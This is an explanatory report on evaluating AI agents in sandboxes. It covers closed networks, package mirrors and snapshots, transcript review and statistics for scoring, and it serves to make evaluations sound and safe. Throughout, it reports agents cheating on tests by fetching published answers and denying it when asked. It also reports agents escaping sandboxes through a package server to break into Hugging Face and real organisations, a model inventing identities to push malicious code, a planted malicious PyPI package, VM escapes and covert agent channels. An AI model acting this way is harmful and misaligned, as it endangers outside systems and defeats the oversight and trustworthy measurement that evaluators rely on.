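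Evaluators can reduce the waste by telling the agent that the network is closed. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and asked them to write new code that behaves the same way. They closed the network but kept the prompt's rules against downloading the original code, because without them agents might waste turns on commands that could not work. For the same benchmark, the prompt in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) names pip, apt and other installers and warns that they will fail.

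A closed network also cuts the agent off from documentation. CAISI found that agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install packages, but in security challenges they also read software manuals and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of large numbers and their factors. Some codes are secure only because their numbers are hard to factor, so a lookup can replace a calculation that would take far too long. Pre-installing tools doesn't restore access to these sources. The natural-science benchmark partly makes up for this with a second version of its agent, which can search reference material on the tasks that include it.

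Written rules can have the same effect as a closed network. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with a known flaw, CAISI's old prompt barred them from looking up more information about the flaw. CAISI later decided this was too broad, since human researchers routinely download the software's source code to study it, and rewrote the rule to allow that.

Finally, the agent may give up, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did in the Equifax simulation. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on business software and found that failed runs were more likely than successful ones to end after almost no commands. A few failed runs instead continued past 30 commands without making progress.

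Some evaluators leave tools out on purpose. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a sandbox with no internet, compiler or Python, where agents had to find inputs that trigger a flaw and submit them to a server. The researchers wanted the number of submissions to reflect each agent's strategy, so they kept agents from building the program and testing inputs privately. *DuMateBench* (2026) removes tools to see whether agents notice, and lets them install permitted packages or find another method. Failing for lack of a tool is a fair result in these tests, but it doesn't show what the model could do on an ordinary computer.

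### How an open network raises a score

Liu and Han closed the network because agents had used it to fetch the published repair. In their early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models did this in 312 of 439 attempts. Of those 312 attempts, 96 percent passed, compared with 71 percent of attempts that never used the network. The 25-point gap may overstate or understate the benefit, because agents may have looked up answers more often on some kinds of task than on others. Claude models fetched the repair in only 4 of 445 attempts, so an open network would have distorted the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

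Estimates of cheating on hacking challenges have risen sharply. In 2025, CAISI found that three of GPT-5's Cybench successes and one of o3's came from answers posted online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search and 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. They counted an attempt as cheating if the agent looked for a published solution or searched its own sandbox for the answer, but not if it only read documentation or researched a technique. Models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges on average, but only 26.1 percent without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them without any sign of cheating.

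Counting only the clean passes can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, 11 of them with signs of cheating, so it scored 83 percent counting every pass and 35 percent counting only the clean ones. Kouremetis and colleagues then added an instruction not to search for the solution or read the answer directly. Opus 4.8 passed 20 challenges under that instruction and 14 under a harsher one, all cleanly. The model could evidently solve many of the challenges whose solutions it had looked up, so treating those passes as failures would have greatly understated its ability.

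AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its security tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts at all kinds of cheating, including attacks on systems outside the test, and AISI regards them as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published results.

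Evaluators can't solve the problem by allowing only package managers, because packages can contain the answer. CAISI saw o3 use pip to install the latest version of a library it was supposed to repair and then read the corrected code. When Yang and colleagues opened the internet on ProgramBench, agents sometimes obtained the original program's source code through a package manager. The prompt had forbidden this, but a panel of nine language-model judges flagged 36 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1 percent for GPT 5 mini. The judges disagreed on at least 40 percent of tasks for each of the three stronger models, often about whether an agent was allowed to read the code of other packages its program used. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was simpler and more reliable.

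Access to answers doesn't always help. In *SWE-Master* (2026), researchers normally stopped their coding agent from retrieving finished repairs through git, which tracks versions of code. When they lifted the block, the agent's score fell slightly. They suspect the agent was bad at this kind of cheating because it had trained with the block in place. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that agents didn't reliably do better after coming across a web page about the test, but did much better when they retrieved an explicit answer, scoring 74 percent on such questions in one medical test.

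Many benchmarks leave the network setting to whoever runs them. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed tests in which models repair security flaws and found none that blocks the internet at the network level, even though a model could find the published repair by searching the web. However, blocking the internet would remove part of what a test should measure when looking things up is part of the job. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes this point about tests on the live web and recommends dating the tasks and their answers so that evaluators can tell when either is out of date.

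### Tasks made impossible by accident

A closed network can make a task impossible without anyone noticing. OpenAI gave two examples in its August 2026 report on the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a training run in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept working for a long time and tried to get around the restriction. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and it also looked for help outside the task.

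OpenAI found that the models involved in the incident had increasingly learned during training to probe their surroundings, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. It also found that agents were more likely to go out of bounds on harder tasks and when they were allowed to work for longer. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to guarantee, at the scale of its training, that every task is solvable. Something similar happened when AISI misconfigured a security test. The model couldn't solve it and eventually tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

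A run like the spreadsheet one doesn't measure spreadsheet skill. Every model that stays within the rules will fail the task, so a zero doesn't show that a model can't fill in a spreadsheet. If an agent got the files by breaking out of its sandbox, a pass would mostly reflect its ability to break out. The transcript might be useful evidence of how the agent behaves under pressure, but the evaluator should keep the result out of the capability score.

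Impossible tasks also lower the highest score that any model can reach. In OpenAI's own runs, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some may only be very hard, but if all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score

700 ÷ 898 ≈ 78 percent.

If the impossible tasks were excluded, Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 22 percent of the solvable tasks, instead of 17 percent of all tasks. OpenAI considers the impossible tasks a significant reason agents began probing their sandboxes, so leaving such tasks in a test is a safety problem as well as a measurement problem.

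### How to read the transcripts

When a model scores low in a test on a closed network, evaluators can use the transcripts to estimate how much of the shortfall comes from missing tools. Asking the model isn't enough, because AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and the installation benchmarks show that agents often claim a tool works when it doesn't.

The evaluator should start by searching every transcript for failed downloads, using terms such as "could not resolve host", "temporary failure in name resolution", "unable to locate package", "command not found" and "no module named". On a closed network, pip's output may end with a misleading message that it found no matching distribution, even for a package that exists, such as h5py. The network error appears a few lines earlier.

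This search misses agents that never tried to install anything. A sensible agent won't try if it has been told that installations will fail, as in the ProgramBench prompts, and its transcript may then contain no errors. The evaluator also has to look for places where the agent mentions a tool it would have used or starts writing a replacement for one. If the network was open, the evaluator should search the successful runs too, for visits to pages that contain the solution and for downloads of newer versions of the software under test.

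Language models can do much of this reading. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends a joint paper with AISI that covers how to prepare the logs, design a scanner and check its results against human judgement, with examples in the open-source tool Inspect Scout. CAISI began with model reviewers that flagged too much, then narrowed their instructions after people had checked the results. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what not to flag. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model reviewer overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a plain text search and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

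Next, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent needed the tool. An error message isn't enough to show this. In the business-software tests, successful and failed runs had similar rates of command and download errors, so agents usually recovered from them. The evaluator can first check whether any model solved the same task after the same download failed. If one did, the task doesn't strictly require the tool, though a weaker model might still depend on it. The evaluator can also look at whether the reference solution uses the tool, and at what the agent did after the download failed. If an agent can't install h5py but writes a parser that reads the weather file correctly, then reports the highest temperature in May instead of March, the missing package didn't cause the failure. If the evidence is unclear, it is safer to assume that the agent needed the tool, at least when the score will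 support a claim that the model can't do something.

The last step is to classify each result. The table gives one way to do it.

| What the transcript shows | What it is evidence of | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't get a tool it needed and had no practical substitute | Neither ability nor inability | Failure in the lowest estimate, success in the highest |
| The agent ran out of steps or time after repeated failed installations | Unclear | Failure in the lowest estimate, success in the highest |
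| A download failed, but the agent found another way and then made a mistake | Inability, at least on this attempt | Failure |
| The agent gave up, or never looked for a tool it could have obtained | A weakness when working alone, which a person could correct with a hint | Failure, with a note |
| Part of the task is missing, such as an input file | Nothing about the model's skill | Remove the task for every model until someone repairs it |
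| The sandbox or the scoring script crashed | Nothing | Run it again, or leave it out |
| The agent passed with an answer it had looked up | Neither ability nor inability | Failure in the lowest estimate, success in the highest |

Liu and Han similarly leave out attempts lost to infrastructure faults, but they score an attempt that reaches its step or time limit like any other. Scoring those attempts is reasonable for comparing scaffolds, but an evaluator judging whether an agent is unable to do a task should check whether failed installations used up the limit.

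### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 60 tasks on a closed network and it solves 15, a score of 25 percent. The evaluator finds failed downloads in 30 of the transcripts. The agent solved 8 of those 30 tasks without the tool, and the other 22 are among its 45 failures.

The evaluator reads the transcripts of the 22 failed attempts closely. In ten, the agent found a working substitute but then made a mistake in the task itself, so these remain failures. In the other 12, the agent needed a tool it could not install, and the transcript doesn't show whether it would have solved the task with that tool.

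If it would have solved none of the 12, the score stays at

15 ÷ 60 = 25 percent.

If it would have solved all of them, the score becomes

(15 + 12) ÷ 60 = 27 ÷ 60 = 45 percent.

The score with tools could therefore lie between 25 and 45 percent if nothing else changes. If the evaluator had blamed the network for all 22 failures with a failed download, the upper limit would have been 37 ÷ 60, or about 62 percent, so the close reading removed a lot of unwarranted uncertainty.

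An evaluator could estimate a figure inside the range from the agent's success rate on the other tasks, but it would be only a guess, and an inability claim shouldn't rest on it. The agent solved 15 of the 48 tasks on which no needed tool was missing, or about 31 percent, and at that rate it would solve about four of the 12. Tasks that require specialist tools may be harder than the rest, though, or they may be easy once the tool is installed, as the weather-file task is.

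The range holds only if nothing else changes. Supplying tools could save the agent enough steps to solve some of the other 33 failed tasks, which would push the score above 45 percent. The range also leaves out variation between runs.

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If a developer's safety case requires the model to score below 60 percent, even the highest estimate meets the requirement, though 60 tasks is a small sample. If the limit is 20 percent, the model has already exceeded it, and better tools would only strengthen that conclusion. If the limit is 35 percent, the evaluator has to rerun the 12 tasks with the tools in place to tell which side the model is on.

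## Giving agents package access without opening the internet

To rerun the 12 unclear tasks with the tools in place, an evaluator has to get those tools into the sandbox. Giving the sandbox internet access is the easiest way, but in 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI used it to break into real systems or target real people. Evaluators have safer ways to give an agent most of what it would install on an ordinary computer.

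### Five ways to supply tools

| Arrangement, from most closed to most open | Main cost | Can another evaluator repeat the test? | What the test leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image with a broad toolkit | Building and updating the image | Yes, with the same image | Installing and configuring tools |
| Offline snapshot of packages | Collecting packages and their dependencies | Yes, with the same snapshot | Finding and using anything outside the snapshot |
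| Mirror with approved packages | Reviewing packages, and running and securing a server | Yes, if the evaluator freezes the versions | Using tools that nobody approved |
| Tools supplied by a person on request | Staff time during every run | Only roughly | Finding a download and getting it to work unaided |
| Supervised internet access | Monitoring, staff on call and risk to outsiders | Hardly, because websites change | Little about installation, but looked-up answers can inflate the score |

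A fixed image still tests whether the agent can pick the right program and call it correctly, but not whether it can resolve version conflicts. The evaluator has to rebuild the image to add a tool, and the rebuilt image may change the scores. Anyone who wants to compare this year's models with last year's needs to keep the old image too.

An offline snapshot is a copy of many packages from a single date, stored on a disk inside the sandbox. The evaluator changes pip's settings so that `pip install h5py` looks in a local folder instead of contacting PyPI. The agent uses the same command as it would with internet access, and pip still has to find compatible versions. Gathering the dependencies is most of the work. Ober, in a white paper on developing AI software offline, describes a developer who asks permission to use three packages, and puts the number of dependencies in a standard AI environment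 at more than 300. Pip can collect these automatically, but the evaluator must repeat the download for each processor type and Python version in use.

Consumer products already use mirrors. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary web requests from the user's code but let pip and npm fetch packages through intermediary servers. Approving 300 dependencies one at a time, at five minutes each, would take a reviewer 25 hours. A mirror is a running service that many sandboxes may share, and it often has its own internet connection for fetching packages it doesn't yet hold.

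When a person supplies the tools, the agent writes down what it wants and the person fetches it. The requests are a clear record of which tools the agent would choose, but handling them takes a lot of time. In a test of 122 runs, with three requests per run and ten minutes per request, the work would come to

122 × 3 × 10 = 3,660 minutes = 61 hours.

In BixBench3, Koch and colleagues saved human labour by having a language model judge requests for access to extra websites. The reviewer, whether a person or a model, also needs a rule for vague requests. If the agent asks for "something that reads HDF5" and one reviewer supplies h5py while another asks for a package name, the two reviewers have run different tests. Evaluators can reduce the problem by recording each decision and reusing it in later runs.

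Under supervised access, the agent can reach the internet while people or monitoring programs watch. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored model. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and they have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. An agent can do a lot of harm in an hour, so blocking an action before it happens is much safer than only reporting it.

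### OpenAI's sandbox and the July 2026 incident

Until July 2026, OpenAI gave many of its agents package access through a mirror. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set network rules separately from the container, and they varied by task set. Some runs had no internet or tools, and others could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

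Containers got packages mainly through Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI hosted itself, so they didn't contact public registries directly. OpenAI wanted agents to be able to install what they needed with little outside contact, and it expected this setup to be more reliable too. But as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and many runs shared the same login for it.

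In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their sandbox through that package service and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Days earlier, OpenAI had found the server compromised, removed the shared login, tightened the rules, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. These repairs fixed the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, but the server still wasn't safe from agents skilled at finding new ones. OpenAI concluded that cutting off a sandbox's direct internet access isn't enough if the sandbox can reach a shared service that is itself connected to the internet.

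An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing Artifactory, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current system, which also reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the system would catch other kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of the same behaviour.

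After the incident, OpenAI paused every run in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. High-risk runs can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, though some may use a store of cached pages. Other research runs can fetch live pages only case by case. OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, and it requires two separate layers of network control so that a failure in one doesn't open a route out. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

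These measures were not enough either. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and got outside its offline environment, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. On 23 October, the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it now isolates models during training and evaluation. Its frontier models train without live internet access in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", where they can browse and search stored web pages and use applications.

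OpenAI had its most capable models attack the new set-up. According to the company's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find ways to escape virtual machines and a way for agents to communicate through the hardware. OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defences, and it now includes such attacks in the evidence for its safety cases.

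OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But pip can't install packages from stored web pages, so if OpenAI reports a low score from an offline test, readers need to know which packages the agents could install as well as which pages they could read.

### Anthropic's and AISI's incidents

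After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

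A small pilot would probably not have exposed the problem. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so 1,000 trials would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including at least one. Checking the connection directly is much more reliable. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

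The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. In one of the cases behind the decision, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific analysis tool that a university hosts online, found a flaw in one of the tool's scripts, and used it to run commands on the university's server. If the evaluator had put a copy of the tool in the sandbox, Claude would have tampered only with the sandbox.

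AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed and be tested under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, according to its *Incident Report*. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in all, with the developers' safety filters against cyberattacks switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

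In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had already gone on for three days. Some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

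An agent that uses fake identities to get a stranger to accept its code might also mislead the person who approves its tool requests. Reviewers should therefore check the package itself and give little weight to the agent's stated reason for requesting it.

AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding monitors that can block actions as they happen. AISI had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the scaffold and system prompt of its Codex product could cut agents' attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1 percent of the usual rate. Evaluators should therefore state a test's limits in the prompt, but they also need network controls because agents may ignore instructions.

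### Harmful and misnamed packages

An agent that installs its own tools can install a harmful one. The tool runs with the agent's permissions, so it could read any passwords in the sandbox, alter the agent's files or use up its time.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied this danger in add-ons that people install to give agents new abilities, not in ordinary PyPI packages. The researchers used language models to write 1,300 harmful tools and hid harmful functions in 5,727 normal ones. Generating a working harmful tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents on average, depending on the model, even though the models had safety training. Existing scanners, including some built for agent tools, missed many of the harmful tools and flagged many harmless ones. A mirror that relies on scanning could therefore let in harmful packages and keep out useful ones. False alarms would probably be especially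 common in security tests, because a legitimate program for exploiting flaws looks a lot like malware.

These error rates are for scanners and don't measure how often an agent would choose a harmful package. An evaluator who runs a mirror can start to measure that from the mirror's log, which records every package an agent requests. Requests for names that don't exist are the easiest to count. If 122 runs produced none, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent of runs (3 ÷ 122).

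Wrong package names are dangerous because an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 read a fictional company's set-up instructions, which named a package that didn't exist on PyPI, and published a malicious package under that name. PyPI removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including one belonging to a security company that scans new packages for malware.

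An agent that requests the wrong package name from an approved mirror gets an error, unless the mirror also carries that package. The evaluator can add protection by holding back new releases. A mirror that offered only packages more than a week old would never have carried the one Mythos 5 published, though it would still let through a harmful package that goes unnoticed for months. An offline snapshot has the same delay, and it also prevents a harmful package from sending stolen data out of the sandbox, provided the sandbox really has no connection.

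### The dispute over full isolation

In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, argues that tests like OpenAI's should run in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet", meaning that no link, however well guarded, joins the machine to an outside network. The argument for an air gap is strongest when the agent is good at breaking into computers, because it could attack any service the evaluator provides.

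One reply concerns cost. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at them around the world. He doubted that the added safety would justify the expense. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training environments are harder to protect because they need many different tools and resources and thousands of researchers keep changing them, but thought the problem could be solved. A month later OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from frontier training, so part of the difficulty was evidently manageable, although this is a smaller step than an air gap.

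AISI opened the network because a fully isolated test can't show what an agent would do with tools it found for itself. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

An agent can install its own tools on an air-gapped machine if an evaluator copies the packages to a disk and carries it over. The agent won't have tools that nobody copied, or anything it would have found by searching the web.

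An air gap also requires the model to run on the isolated side. A developer can do this with its own model, though this has drawbacks. An outside evaluator who uses the model through the developer's servers can't, because the agent's commands have to travel over a network. The closest they can get is a framework like Inspect with the sandbox's network access turned off.

### Does an offline snapshot meet both concerns?

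A snapshot is much safer than a mirror. Its packages are files on a disk inside the sandbox, so an agent has no package server to attack. If each run has its own read-only copy, agents also can't use the packages to leave messages for one another.

The sandbox can still fail. OpenAI's agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, and an agent that escaped onto a connected host could reach the internet from there. A snapshot is therefore safest on a host that has no internet access either. The September escape and Anthropic's open connection both came from configuration mistakes, so before the test the evaluator should try to reach several outside addresses from inside the sandbox.

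Evaluators can also learn most of what they want to know about installation from a snapshot. The agent still has to think of h5py for the weather file, and if it asks for an incompatible version, it gets the same error as it would on an open network. The presence of h5py reveals little in a snapshot of thousands of packages, but it would be a strong hint in a snapshot of 20.

Evaluators can keep out answers by choosing the date of the snapshot. For example, a snapshot with only releases from before the repair would have stopped o3 from using pip to get the corrected library. For ProgramBench, an evaluator would have to leave out the program that agents must recreate. Packages that depend on it would then fail to install, so the evaluator should check that the task doesn't need any of them.

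The evaluator has to add some things to the snapshot by hand, such as Incalmo's code from GitHub, ClamAV's virus definitions and documentation for the agent to read. Licences or size may rule out other programs and data. The agent also can't search the live web for a tool, which could matter when the right program is obscure.

The evaluator's guesses about which tools will matter can still distort the result, though less than with a fixed toolkit, because an unused package only takes up disk space. To improve these guesses, evaluators can ask several recent models before the test which packages they would use for tasks of that kind. They can also include packages that agents requested in earlier runs.

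During the test, the errors show what is missing. Take the 60-task test from the previous section, where 12 failures were unclear and the gap between the lowest and highest estimates was 20 percentage points. Suppose that, with a snapshot, agents request a missing package in five tasks and solve three of them without it. The other two failures are unclear, and the gap shrinks to

2 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

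This doesn't count agents that found a tool missing but never requested it, so the evaluator still has to look for them in the transcripts. If several agents needed the same missing tool, the evaluator can add it to the snapshot and rerun those tasks without opening the network.

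## Testing whether tools were the limit

Once the packages are in a snapshot, an evaluator can measure how much the closed network cost the agent. The quickest way would be to rerun only the 12 unclear tasks, but agents don't solve the same tasks every time, so that would confuse the effect of the tools with luck. Suppose the tools actually made no difference and the agent had a 30 percent chance of solving each of the 12 tasks on any attempt. Rerunning them would still produce about

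12 × 0.3 = 3.6

new successes, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the tools. It is fairer to run all 60 tasks under each condition, which also shows any successes the agent loses.

### Choosing the misuser and the tools

The evaluator should first decide which misuser the test represents, since that determines which tools belong in it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies to state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attacker is. It found that developers' thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities mostly concern either a model that gives significant help to people with little expertise or an AI system that carries out a whole attack without human help. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's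 understanding of offensive security.

A novice can copy an installation command from a website. An undergraduate in the field can name the standard tools and install them by hand if the agent fails, but a system acting alone has nobody to help it.

Next, the evaluator lists what this person could install, preferably before seeing any results. For the undergraduate, the list would include the tools in Kali Linux, the packages in Ubuntu's and Python's registries, and free projects on GitHub. It would probably leave out commercial software that costs thousands of dollars a year and would certainly leave out the private tools of a government hacking team. The Forum notes that developers' thresholds generally don't address highly skilled, well-funded attackers. An evaluator who can't obtain those attackers' tools shouldn't claim to have tested how much the model could help them.

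Evaluators should build the snapshot and the pre-installed toolkit from the same list of tools. If the toolkit includes a debugger that the snapshot lacks, a better score with the toolkit may only show that the snapshot was incomplete. A custom toolkit such as Incalmo needs a separate test condition, because it takes over work that standard tools leave to the agent.

### Three conditions with equal budgets

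The basic comparison has three conditions:

1. **No added tools.** The agent gets a plain sandbox with a closed network.
2. **Package access.** The agent gets the same sandbox with the snapshot added.
3. **Pre-installed toolkit.** The agent gets the same sandbox and snapshot, and the tools on the list are already installed and working.

Package access and the pre-installed toolkit differ only in who installs the tools. The internet is blocked in all three conditions, so agents can't raise their scores by looking up answers.

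The prompt should describe each sandbox accurately. In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) classifies wrong information about the tools as a bug in the agent and says evaluators should fix such bugs before they count a failure against the model. The prompt should therefore tell an agent with a snapshot that pip and apt work, and tell an agent without one that they don't.

Every run gets the same limit on tokens, steps and time, and installation counts toward it. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and the agent uses 60,000 of them getting a decompiler to work, it has 140,000 left for the task, while an agent with the pre-installed toolkit has all 200,000. Equal limits let the evaluator see this disadvantage of self-installation. But a misuser may be able to use far more than 200,000 tokens, so the evaluator can check whether the limit matters by repeating both conditions with 400,000.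 If the gap between the conditions closes, the agent was able to do the installation and the task, but 200,000 tokens weren't enough for both.

The other settings have to match too, including the model version and how much reasoning the model does before it acts. NAAIMES warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so evaluators should use one provider throughout and record which one. They should also mix the conditions in the schedule. If all the package-access runs take place on Monday and all the toolkit runs on Thursday, a change to the provider's servers on Wednesday could look like an effect of the toolkit.

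Evaluators need separate tasks for preparing the test. If they study the agent's failures on the 60 tasks, add tools that fix those failures and then report the score on the same 60, the score will overstate how well the agent does on tasks they haven't studied. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. It suggests starting with 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Reporting on 60 tasks would then require 200 to 300 in total. NAAIMES adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so 20 or 30 extra tasks may be enough to find out which packages agents ask for.

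### Naming the right tool in the prompt

An agent with package access may fail because it can't install a tool or because it never thinks of it. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator can run a fourth condition that keeps the snapshot and adds a line to each prompt naming the right tool, such as "h5py may be useful for this task." If the score rises to match the score with the pre-installed toolkit, the agent could install the tools but hadn't thought to. If the score doesn't change, the agent probably has trouble installing or configuring them, and the transcripts should show where it fails.

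Naming a tool in the prompt can also reveal part of the answer, as an unusual program in the sandbox can. To check for this, the evaluator can add the same line to the prompts for runs with the pre-installed toolkit. The agent has nothing to install in those runs, so if the line raises its score there too, some of the benefit comes from the hint about the task or about which installed program to use.

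METR's guidelines help decide which hints belong in the ordinary prompt. METR treats a missing fact as a superficial problem if adding the same text to every prompt would fix it. A reminder that pip works in the sandbox is that kind of text. METR treats needing a hint that applies to only one task as a real limitation of the model, and "use h5py" is such a hint. The score with named tools should therefore be reported separately from the ordinary score.

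The score that matters depends on who is misusing the model. A security undergraduate would know the common tools and could name them in the prompt, so the score with named tools represents that person better. For a system acting alone, the ordinary score is more realistic. Another model could also supply the hint or do the installation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) points out that testing models one at a time can miss what an adversary could do by combining models with different strengths.

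### Comparing the conditions task by task

In the 60-task example, the agent solved 15 tasks with no added tools. Suppose it solves 22 with package access and 26 with the pre-installed toolkit.

With package access, the agent solved eight tasks that it had failed without it and failed one that it had solved. It solved 14 tasks under both conditions and failed 37 under both. Only the nine tasks whose results changed help the evaluator decide which condition is better, because the other 51 had the same result both times.

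If package access made no difference, each change would be down to chance and equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The evaluator therefore asks how often nine coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to one. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. One of them has nine heads and nine have eight heads, so the probability of at least eight heads is

(1 + 9) ÷ 512 ≈ 0.02.

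Package access could also have made things worse, so the evaluator doubles this to count equally uneven splits in the other direction:

2 × 10 ÷ 512 ≈ 0.04.

This is the p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least this uneven if package access made no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect, so package access probably helped, but the evidence is modest. An evaluator who makes two comparisons should apply a stricter threshold to each, often 0.025, which this result would not meet.

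Moving from package access to the pre-installed toolkit, the agent gained five tasks and lost one. Six coin tosses have 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences, and seven of them contain at least five heads, so

2 × 7 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.22.

A split this uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The evaluator can't conclude that the toolkit helped.

Nor can the evaluator conclude that it was useless. The toolkit raised the score by 4 ÷ 60, or about 7 percentage points, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 14. A gain of 14 points would matter in most safety cases. Even if the toolkit really did turn five failures into successes for every success it lost, an evaluator who saw six changes would need all six to go the same way to get a p-value below 0.05, because a split of six to nothing gives 0.03 and five to one gives 0.22. The chance of that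 is

(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33.

The evaluator would miss a real effect of this size about two times in three. If a test twice as large showed the same pattern, with ten tasks gained and two lost, the p-value would be about 0.04.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two estimated gains, seven tasks with package access and four with pre-installation. The p-values therefore don't show that package access matters more, even though one falls just below the conventional threshold and the other above it.

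### Why one run per task is too few

The paired test treats each result as a single outcome, so it doesn't show whether the agent solves a task every time or only occasionally. When Pu and colleagues repeated their kernel test without changing anything, 18 of 100 results changed. At that rate, about 11 of the 60 results would change between two identical runs, so the nine changes that followed package access are no more than would be expected from chance. Only their direction suggests that the packages helped, since eight of the nine went the same way.

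Suppose 20 of the 60 tasks are borderline for this agent, so that it solves each about half the time, and the other 40 always come out the same way. If the evaluator runs all the tasks twice under identical conditions, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 tasks.

A gap of four tasks, like the one between package access and the toolkit, could easily arise by chance. If the evaluator instead runs each task five times per condition and averages the results, the standard deviation falls to

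3.2 ÷ √5 ≈ 1.4 tasks,

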